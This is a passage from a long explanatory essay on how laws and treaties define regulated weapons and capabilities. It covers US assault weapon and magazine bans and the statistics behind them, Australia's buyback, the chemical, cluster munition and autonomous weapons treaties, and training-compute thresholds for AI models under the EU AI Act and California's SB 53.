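| During the ban, 1995–2004 | 34 | 3.4 | −0.06 |
| After the ban, 2005–2022 | 95 | 5.3 | +0.20 |

Mass shootings were more common during the ban than before it, so the case for the ban depends on the trend, which was rising before 1995 and falling during the ban. The study projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without a ban, and concluded that the law prevented about five mass shootings in ten years. It then extended the trend from the ban years to 2022 and estimated that keeping the ban would have prevented up to 38 more.

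The estimate of five is modest and plausible. The estimate of 38 is much less reliable because it assumes that a slight downward trend over ten years would have continued for another 18. The model doesn't account for the spread of social media or the sharp rise in gun sales during those 18 years. The researchers acknowledge both omissions and say that the margin of error is wider for years further from the ban.

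The model also uses five-year averages instead of yearly numbers, which creates a statistical problem. The average for 1996–2000 shares four of its five years with the average for 1997–2001, so the 53 data points contain much less independent information than 53 separate years would. The standard errors don't account for this overlap, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper is also inconsistent on some details. It gives the total as 184 shootings in one place and 192 in another, and its summary refers to four-year averages.

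The study's best evidence is that attacks involving an assault weapon or large magazine became less frequent during the ban and more frequent afterwards, while the number of other attacks stayed fairly flat. A general cause, such as more media coverage of killers, would presumably have affected both kinds of attack. But the first kind includes attacks with any gun that had a large magazine, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison can't show whether the rifle ban or the magazine ban made the difference.

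They also suggest that a ban might prevent some attempts at mass shootings, because some attackers want to look like soldiers and might lose interest without the right weapon. A simpler explanation is that a fall in the number of mass shootings may partly reflect fewer deaths per shooting, since the data include only attacks with at least four deaths. If a smaller magazine means that an attacker kills three people instead of five, the attack isn't counted.

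### Magazine bans in the states

State laws make it easier to study magazine limits separately. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) examined 69 attacks over 28 years in which at least six victims died. For each state and year, one model estimated the chance of such an attack and another estimated the number of deaths. Both models controlled for ten other factors and gave each state its own baseline, so that a ban wouldn't look effective just because its state had always had few such attacks.

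Attacks with large magazines killed 62% more people on average. States without a magazine ban had such attacks at more than twice the rate of states with one, and more than three times as many deaths a year. The differences remained statistically significant after the adjustments. This comparison is more persuasive than a national trend, because states with and without bans experienced the same changes in media and culture. But 69 attacks are very few for a model with ten control variables and a separate baseline for every state, so a few attacks could change the estimates considerably.

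Other studies also find that magazine limits help, but they differ on how. In *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying*, Webster, McCourt and colleagues used FBI records from 1984 to 2017 and found fewer fatal mass shootings in states that limited magazines. A policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) instead linked the limits to fewer victims per shooting, not to fewer shootings. In the study it summarises, attacks in states with magazine bans killed 38% fewer people, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 57%. The brief found no sign that assault weapon bans affected the rate of mass public shootings.

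The different thresholds may explain some of this disagreement. A study that counts only attacks with at least six deaths leaves out less deadly attacks, while a study with a lower threshold includes them as attacks with fewer victims.

The criminologist Gary Kleck doubts that magazine size matters much. The usual argument for a limit is that an attacker who has to reload gives people time to run away or tackle him. In *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings* (2016), Kleck examined news reports of 23 attacks with large magazines in which the attacker shot more than six people. Bystanders may have stopped the attacker during a reload in only one of them. All 23 attackers had several guns or several magazines, so they could have kept firing with short pauses. Kleck estimates that changing a magazine takes two to four seconds.

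This is a good reason not to expect a large effect from a ten-round limit. But it doesn't show that the limit is useless, because attackers with large magazines rarely have to reload when bystanders could intervene. Kleck's cases also can't show how many people escaped during the pauses. To find out what happens when attackers have smaller magazines, researchers have to compare places or periods with different laws, as Klarevas and colleagues did.

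Kleck adds that attackers are known to have used large magazines in less than a third of 1% of mass shootings. Lundberg and colleagues put the figure at 60% (116 of 192 attacks) for assault weapons and large magazines together. Kleck was presumably counting any shooting with several victims, and reports of such shootings rarely mention the magazine. RAND (2026) warns that different definitions of a mass shooting produce inconsistent estimates of how common these attacks are and whether they are increasing.

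Campaigners for bans tend to cite raw casualty figures, which partly reflect what the attackers intended. Everytown Research, part of a gun control group, found that mass shooters with an assault weapon or large magazine shot four times as many people as those with neither. A person who plans to kill a crowd is more likely to buy such equipment than one who starts shooting during an argument, so some of this difference would remain even if all the attackers had ten-round magazines.

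Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* covers 1974 to 2020, during which Canada banned "paramilitary style" guns and limited magazine sizes. The death rate from mass homicide declined gradually, but the study found no change it could link to either measure. Canada has far fewer such attacks than the United States, so the study could have missed a large effect.

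### RAND's ratings

In January 2026, RAND published the fifth and final edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, which draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun law. The table shows RAND's ratings for the two bans, as NRA-ILA quotes them.

| Outcome | Assault weapon bans | Large-capacity magazine bans |
|---|---|---|
| All gun homicides | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Number of mass shootings | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |
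| Deaths in mass shootings | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |

RAND rates evidence as "limited" when at least one study without serious flaws found a statistically significant effect, even if other studies were unclear. "Moderate" and "supportive" ratings require several studies that found effects in the same direction. RAND uses "inconclusive" when the results conflict or are too uncertain to show whether a law helps or hurts, so this rating does not mean that the law failed. In 2023, RAND said that policies with weak evidence "might well be quite effective".

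"Limited" is a low rating, but few policies received even that for mass shootings. Rosanna Smart, who helped lead the project, told Governing in 2023 that magazine bans were the only policy that had. By the final edition, laws requiring a permit to buy a gun had too, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

NRA-ILA used the final edition to argue against Virginia's ban before the state passed it. Its article quotes the ratings accurately, including the one for magazines and mass shootings, but then refers to the "observed inefficacy" of both bans, as though researchers had looked carefully and seen no effect. Lee Williams, who writes for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, dismisses the same edition as anti-gun. His main complaint, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, is that Arnold Ventures,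 Laura and John Arnold's philanthropy, pays for the project. NRA-ILA also mentions the Arnolds, but argues that their support for gun control makes RAND's failure to find evidence for the bans more telling.

People who favour gun control can also overstate the review. The Trace (2023), a news site about gun violence, wrote that an earlier edition had more evidence that several policies, including magazine limits, were effective "in reducing violence". The evidence for magazine limits concerned mass shootings, not violence in general. RAND found no clear effect on murder, so supporters and opponents of the limits can both cite the review accurately, but for different outcomes.

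NRA-ILA also quotes James Alan Fox, a criminologist who wrote in 2012 that mass killers find the means to kill "no matter what laws" stand in their way. Fox is the second author of the 2024 study, which suggests that the federal ban prevented about five mass shootings in ten years. This finding can be reconciled with his earlier statement, since 34 other mass shootings took place while the ban was in force.

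### How a real effect can go undetected

Suppose a country has four mass shootings a year, and a ban reduces that by 30%, to 2.8. We would expect about 40 shootings in the ten years before the ban and about 28 in the ten years after it. The ban would have prevented about 12 attacks and saved dozens of lives, which most people would call a success.

A researcher might still be unable to prove it, because the number of shootings also varies by chance. If shootings happen independently of each other, the typical random variation in a count is about its square root. A decade with an expected 40 shootings could easily have 34 or 46. For the difference between two counts, the standard error is the square root of their sum:

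√(40 + 28) ≈ 8.2

The gap of 12 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually require about two before they call a result statistically significant, so a reviewer might well classify the study as inconclusive.

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. In this example it is only about 30%, so about seven in ten such studies would miss the effect of a ban that works. To reach 80%, a common target, the researcher would need about 37 years of data from before the ban took effect and another 37 from after, but the federal ban lasted only ten years.

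Low statistical power also means that studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. If there were 40 shootings before the ban, the number afterwards would have to fall to 24 or fewer, a drop of at least 40%, for the result to be significant. A study of a ban that really prevents 30% of shootings could therefore find a significant effect only by overestimating it. This is a reason to treat the large estimates for magazine bans with caution, even if the bans do save lives.

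The effect of feature bans on mass shootings is hard to measure. Some attackers imitate others, so attacks may come in clusters, and the long-term trend has been upwards. Andrew Morral, who led RAND's project, writes in *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) that mass shootings did decline during the federal ban by some definitions, but that they are so rare and variable that even fairly strong effects are hard to detect reliably. Comparing states helps separate a ban's effect from national trends, but RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that 50 states are still a small sample.

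Studies of all gun homicides have a different problem, which is that other causes can hide a ban's effect. With about 20,000 deaths a year, chance alone changes the total by less than 1%, but drug markets, policing and the economy can change it by far more. A feature ban could probably affect only a few percent of the deaths at most. More data would not help much unless researchers could also separate the ban's effect from the effects of these other causes.

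### Australia's ban and buyback

Australia made a much bigger change. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and within weeks the federal and state governments adopted the National Firearms Agreement. It banned semi-automatic rifles and both semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns for most civilians. These categories depend on how a gun loads, so a maker couldn't get around them by removing a bayonet mount. Owners had to give up the newly banned guns, and the government bought roughly 650,000 of them. Every gun owner also needed a licence and a genuine reason to have a gun, and had to register each one.

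The effect on mass shootings looks large. In the 18 years up to and including the Port Arthur shooting, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five people died. In the next ten years it had none. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven in ten years, and the chance of none would have been less than one in a thousand. A large enough effect can therefore be detected even when the events are rare.

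But the comparison doesn't prove that the law was responsible. New Zealand, a similar country, let people keep many semi-automatic rifles and also went more than 20 years without an attack on that scale, until a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Mass shootings also remained possible under the Australian law. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, using guns that one of them owned legally.

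The effect on other gun deaths is more disputed. Ramchand and Saunders conclude in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* that the strongest evidence is consistent with reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. They also note that homicides, suicides and mass shootings were already declining before 1996. This may be partly because some states had acted earlier. Victoria and other states tightened registration and restricted certain military-style guns in the 1980s and early 1990s, after mass shootings in Melbourne and Sydney (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2020).

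Gilmour and colleagues tried to deal with this in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018). They compared gun deaths with deaths by other means, reasoning that changes such as better mental health care would reduce both. Suicides without guns also fell, by 4.4% a year. After accounting for that decline, they found no additional reduction in gun suicides among women, and the trend among men got worse. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), they thought that changes to gun laws in 1991 had probably done more than the 1996 agreement to reduce gun suicide and homicide.

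In *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, Lee and Suardi searched the data for sudden changes without specifying in advance when the law took effect. They found no evidence that the agreement had a large effect on gun homicide or suicide. Because their method is best suited to detecting immediate effects, it could miss a gradual one that came from fewer households having guns.

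If the agreement did reduce suicides, the ban on particular features is unlikely to be the reason. A single-shot rifle is as dangerous to a suicidal person as a semi-automatic one. Licensing and the removal of guns from homes are more plausible explanations. The features matter much more for mass shootings, where the attacker needs to fire many times before anyone can stop him.

### Features that matter to the shooter

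The evidence roughly fits the idea that a feature ban works only if it changes what a shooter can do. Most of the features covered by the 1994 gun ban made little difference to what a shooter could do, and studies of such bans have found no clear effect on murder or mass shootings. Some evidence supports limits on magazine size, which affects how often a shooter has to reload. Australia banned whole types of firing mechanism, and its mass shootings nearly stopped for decades.

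Banning a feature closely connected to harm isn't enough, though. The 1994 magazine ban did this, but it failed to reduce criminal use of large magazines in its early years because tens of millions were exempt. Australia also bought back the guns it banned, so nobody can tell from these cases how much of the difference in results came from choosing better features and how much came from removing the existing stock.

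Researchers can't fully separate the effects of rifle bans from those of magazine bans in the American evidence either. CBS News counted 11 states and Washington, D.C., with assault weapon bans in force in early 2026, and one more state with a ban due to begin that year. All of them also restricted magazines, and only three other states had a magazine ban alone. To isolate the effect of rifle bans, researchers have to rely on those three states and on differences in when each law took effect. The gap between "limited" and "inconclusive" may partly reflect this shortage of data.

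Even so, a legislature that could pass only one of the two bans should probably choose the magazine limit, which is harder to design around. The limit would work sooner if it also covered magazines people already own, but these are unregistered and easy to hide, so many owners would probably keep them.

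## Weapons treaties that define by purpose or by design

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans holding toxic chemicals for prohibited purposes. It doesn't rely on a list of forbidden substances because some chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, and armies have used it as a weapon since 1915. Other treaties define weapons by what their designers meant them to do, or by technical characteristics like those in American gun laws.

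### The purpose criterion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes the treaty's definition, which begins with a very broad test of capability. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". That covers chlorine, most pesticides and many medicines. The definition also includes *precursors*, the ingredients of such chemicals.

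An exception, the *purpose criterion*, then removes nearly all of these chemicals from the ban. A toxic chemical doesn't count as a weapon if its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for industrial, medical and other peaceful purposes, and for protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. Armies may use chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, and police may use them for law enforcement. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the treaty doesn't define "chemical weapons purposes", so nobody can argue that a new way of poisoning people is allowed because the treaty doesn't mention it.

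Under this test, police may fire a canister of tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not use the same canister as a method of warfare.

The words about types and quantities let outsiders check a government's stated intentions. Suppose a state says it keeps sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks. A few grams would be plausible, but testing masks doesn't require ten tonnes.

For hardware, the treaty uses a design test. A shell or spray tank is a chemical weapon only if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. A farmer's crop sprayer isn't a chemical weapon even if a terrorist fills it with nerve agent, though the nerve agent still is. Each part counts separately, so a government can't escape the ban by storing its chemicals and empty shells in separate buildings.

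People can still disagree about which purposes the treaty allows. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 people, and the gas killed over 120 of the hostages. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, a purpose the treaty allows. It took until 2021 for the treaty's members to vote that spraying such drugs into the air is inconsistent with that exception.

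### Why the treaty also has lists

Inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, because most people with swimming pools own one. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, which guide what governments declare and where inspectors go.

| Schedule | What it contains | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals made as weapons, with few other uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
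| 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | For most of them, a plant must declare more than 1 tonne a year and is open to inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | A plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and is open to inspection above 200 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can legally make a Schedule 3 chemical, while an unlisted chemical counts as a weapon if somebody holds it to poison people. The schedules are an imperfect proxy for danger, but they only decide where inspectors look first. A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may avoid routine inspections, but the new molecule is still illegal as a weapon.

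### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, and the treaty's drafters didn't list them in its schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found a perfume bottle containing the agent, died that July. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

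The agent was illegal even though the schedules did not list it, because putting it on a man's front door had no plausible permitted purpose. In November 2019 the members agreed to add several groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists. Once the change took effect in June 2020, states had to declare any production of those chemicals and keep within the one-tonne limit.

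The new lists were out of date within weeks. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled two of the newly listed groups but wasn't itself on the list. A ban that only listed chemicals would have allowed this one, whether or not its makers had changed it to avoid the list.

The purpose criterion settled the legal question in both cases but prevented neither attack. A few grams of nerve agent can kill many people, but a research laboratory could also reasonably hold that amount, so the quantity test is much better at exposing an army's stockpile than an assassin's supply.

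### What inspectors can count

The treaty has worked well against stockpiles. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed that all of it had been destroyed by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its share. A few countries, including Egypt and North Korea, have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

Inspectors also visit ordinary factories, which they did 241 times in 2019. Much of their work resembles an audit. Suppose an ink factory declares that it bought 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. Its records show that 80 tonnes went into ink, and the inspectors find 5 tonnes in the tanks. The owner has to explain the other 15 tonnes. The inspectors check whether his account of his purpose fits the amounts, which they can do without knowing what he was thinking.

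Courts can use quantities in a similar way. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, before the treaty existed. Iraq had no ink industry that could have used so much.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how much inspections matter. It too has a purpose criterion, which bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, an original member, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

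The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older treaty, because the Soviet programme grew during the Cold War, while the chemical treaty took effect after it, when many governments were glad to be rid of weapons that were expensive to store. Germs are also harder to audit than chemicals because they multiply. A laboratory can quickly grow a large stock from one small vial, so an inspector learns little by measuring what is in the freezer. An AI model would be even harder to audit this way because it costs almost nothing to copy.

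Even for chemicals, counting fails when the legitimate use is large. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules, and countries need large amounts of it to treat water. Each cylinder became a chemical weapon once the air force set it aside for an attack, but inspectors could establish that purpose only after the attack.

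### Lasers and white phosphorus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Two of its protocols define the weapons they cover by the designer's purpose, and neither has inspectors.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these can damage eyes, so a ban on every laser capable of blinding a soldier would have covered equipment that no army would give up. The protocol allows blindness as a side effect of such lasers. It still covers a weapon if blinding is only one of its combat functions, so a maker can't avoid the ban by adding a second function. The Texas AI law lacks this safeguard because it uses the phrase "with the sole intent".

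The protocol seems to have worked, since no army is known to have used such weapons widely. But governments had little to lose by agreeing to it, because the weapons were not yet in general service. Manufacturers can still sell *dazzlers*, lasers designed to blind people temporarily.

The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. It forbids dropping them from aircraft on targets in populated areas and sets looser rules for those fired from the ground, but it doesn't ban them outright.

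White phosphorus shows the weakness of this definition. It catches fire on contact with air and can burn through flesh to the bone, but armies buy many white phosphorus shells for their thick smoke, which hides troops. The protocol excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke munitions. In Fallujah in 2004, American artillery crews fired white phosphorus at insurgents to drive them out of trenches, then killed them with high explosive. The protocol's definition still did not cover the shells, because it depends on what a munition was designed to do, even when soldiers fire it for another purpose.

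The chemical treaty doesn't fill this gap because it allows military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as creating smoke or causing burns. Campaigners would prefer to define incendiary weapons by their effects, which would cover white phosphorus but also smoke shells that armies fire over empty fields. A simpler, use-based rule would prohibit firing white phosphorus over populated areas for any reason, so no one would have to prove what the designer or the soldier intended.

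### The exemption for some cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called *submunitions*. An American M26 rocket carries 644 of them. Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped to found the campaign against cluster munitions, objects mainly that they cover too wide an area to separate soldiers from civilians, and that many submunitions fail to explode at first and kill people for years afterwards, as landmines do.

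The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them. It exempts a weapon only if it has all five of these characteristics:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it hasn't exploded
- each also has an electronic feature that makes it inactive if that mechanism fails, for instance because its battery has run down

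The first three requirements are meant to prevent harm over a wide area, and the last two to prevent harm after the battle. The German SMArt 155 shell qualifies because it releases two large submunitions that search for armoured vehicles.

Some governments wanted to exempt any weapon with a low enough failure rate. Israel's M85 submunition had a self-destruct mechanism and failed only about 1% of the time in tests. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and other researchers studied M85s on the ground and estimated that about 10% had failed. Tests use carefully stored ammunition on firm, flat soil, conditions that are often absent in war.

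Like the American assault weapons ban of 1994, this exemption uses a list of features, but weapons with these features are legal. To sell a legal alternative to a cluster munition, a manufacturer has to build a weapon with far fewer explosives, each aimed at a vehicle. Designing around the ban this way therefore removes most of the danger, unlike taking the bayonet mount off a rifle. The requirement to have all five features also matters, because the M85 would have passed a test for self-destruction alone.

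### Use, stockpiles and withdrawals

There is no confirmed case of a country using, making or transferring cluster munitions after joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), which summarises the campaign's latest annual report. Forty-two members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. DanChurchAid, a charity that works on mine clearance, reports that members have no declared stockpiles left to destroy. Of the 28 members that reported contaminated land, 18 have finished clearing it, according to an official paper by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026).

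The record is much worse outside the convention. Mines Action Canada lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen countries, none of them party to the convention, still make the weapons or reserve the right to. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but it has since resumed production under a contract with the US Department of Defense. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August the US State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

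The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117. MAG (2026), another mine clearance charity, says the total rose by nearly 240% in a year, which implies a little over 300 casualties in 2024. Many casualties go unreported, so part of the rise could reflect better records.

The perfect record of the convention's 112 members is weaker evidence than it looks, because most countries that expected to need cluster munitions didn't join. The destruction of 179 million submunitions is more persuasive, because armies had paid for those weapons and governments can no longer use them, sell them or give them to an ally at war.

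A country can also leave a treaty. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first in the convention's history, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and that Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the landmine treaty during the war, though the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow that.

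The landmine treaty has one of the clearer definitions in weapons law. It covers mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and so leaves out mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The five countries that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus. They left because they decided, after Russia invaded Ukraine, that they might need the weapon, not because the definition was vague or other members were cheating.

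Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain this, because none took effect before the last week of that year.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks a target without a human operator intervening. CCW members have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, and in September 2026 their group of experts agreed on a description. Nearly 130 countries accepted it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

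The description depends on capability. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening, in a way that results in loss of life. It would presumably cover a drone with both manual and automatic modes, even when a pilot is flying it.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the description may be broader than governments intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Sari argues that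 equipment could then count as part of a weapon just because it can contribute, and that governments might have to review its legality as if it were a weapon.

Such a broad description does little harm if the rules attached to it are narrow. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, contains several kinds of rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two more in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The table sorts the main ones.

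| Proposed rule | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate | GGE on LAWS | A characteristic |
| No making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | GGE on LAWS | A characteristic |
| Operators must be able to switch the weapon off, or it must disable itself | GGE on LAWS | A characteristic |
| No use when the effects can't be anticipated and limited | GGE on LAWS | Both the weapon and the circumstances |
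| No attacks on civilians | GGE on LAWS | Use |
| Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks | GGE on LAWS | Use |
| No weapons designed or used to be triggered by people | ICRC | Either design or use |
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | ICRC | Use |

The draft's outright prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The ICRC wants its two additions partly so that a treaty would do more than repeat existing law.

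The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people borrows the wording of the landmine treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of killing someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. The phrase "designed or used" would avoid the white phosphorus problem, because an army couldn't excuse an attack on people by saying that the weapon was designed to attack tanks.

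The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in the meantime.

Campaigners have also pressed for requirements on how the weapons work. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people using it. According to the ICRC, a similar requirement was back in the text by the summer.

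It would be hard to verify any of these rules in the way that the OPCW verifies chemical stocks. Inspectors could count drones, but a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for a human decision and one that doesn't, or between one that targets tanks and one that targets people. An army could change either setting after the inspectors left. Investigators might learn more from records of actual attacks, which would favour the rules about use, provided that armies kept the records and handed them over.

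### The November review conference

Before the experts' last session, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September text as an incomplete record of the progress made but good enough to start negotiations from. The decision on whether to negotiate fell to a CCW review conference in Geneva in November.

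*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference ended. Løvold favours a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates told him in the corridors. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal, and Russia and the United States gradually weakened this one. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed ninety minutes later.

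The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without saying what it would contain or whether it would be binding. They have therefore not decided whether to ban a characteristic or regulate use, and either country can veto any decision.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, which works by consensus. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing stricter treaties without the major military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

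## Whether a dangerous AI capability can be defined and measured

A government that wants to restrict dangerous AI models could define them by an input such as training compute, by the abilities they show in tests, or by an outcome such as being able to cause a catastrophe. The outcome is what people worry about, but nobody can safely observe it. Training compute is much easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

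### Thresholds for training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same label to a model below the threshold, for instance because the model does well in tests or has many business users.

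California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents.

Developers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

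operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token in the training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts. The table applies the formula to three real models and an invented one.

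| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

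The formula covers only the main training run, but Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several other kinds of computing that a law might or might not count. Developers often use one model to write training data for another. When a training run crashes, engineers restart it from a saved copy and repeat some of the work. If a model keeps learning after its release, the count might keep rising indefinitely.

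Under the EU Act's preamble, the total includes the computing used to generate synthetic data. California and New York count the original training and any later training or fine-tuning, according to Davis Polk. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate practice problems. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the practice problems count, which puts the model above the American threshold, and 9 × 10^25 if they don't. A company near the threshold could stay below it by moving work into a category that isn't counted, and regulators would have to audit its training records to find out.

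### Small models that beat larger ones

Thresholds based on training compute assume that more compute makes a model more capable. This was a fairly good assumption until September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model and a much smaller version, o1-mini. OpenAI had trained both to work through a problem in many steps before answering, using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers.

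Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at maths and programming, even though it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so they rely on a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which put it at about 100 billion parameters. They warn that this figure may be wrong. If it is right, OpenAI would have needed to train o1-mini on about 167 trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reaching the EU's threshold would have taken only 17 trillion, so o1-mini may have come close to it.

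The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a clearer example in January 2025, because it published its figures. Its R1 model did about as well as o1 on maths and programming tests. DeepSeek made R1 by applying more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which it trained with about a third of the computation needed to meet the EU threshold.

Models like these get much of their ability from *inference compute*, the computing they use while answering. A developer can report training compute to a regulator as a one-off total, but inference compute depends on how much each user will pay for an answer.

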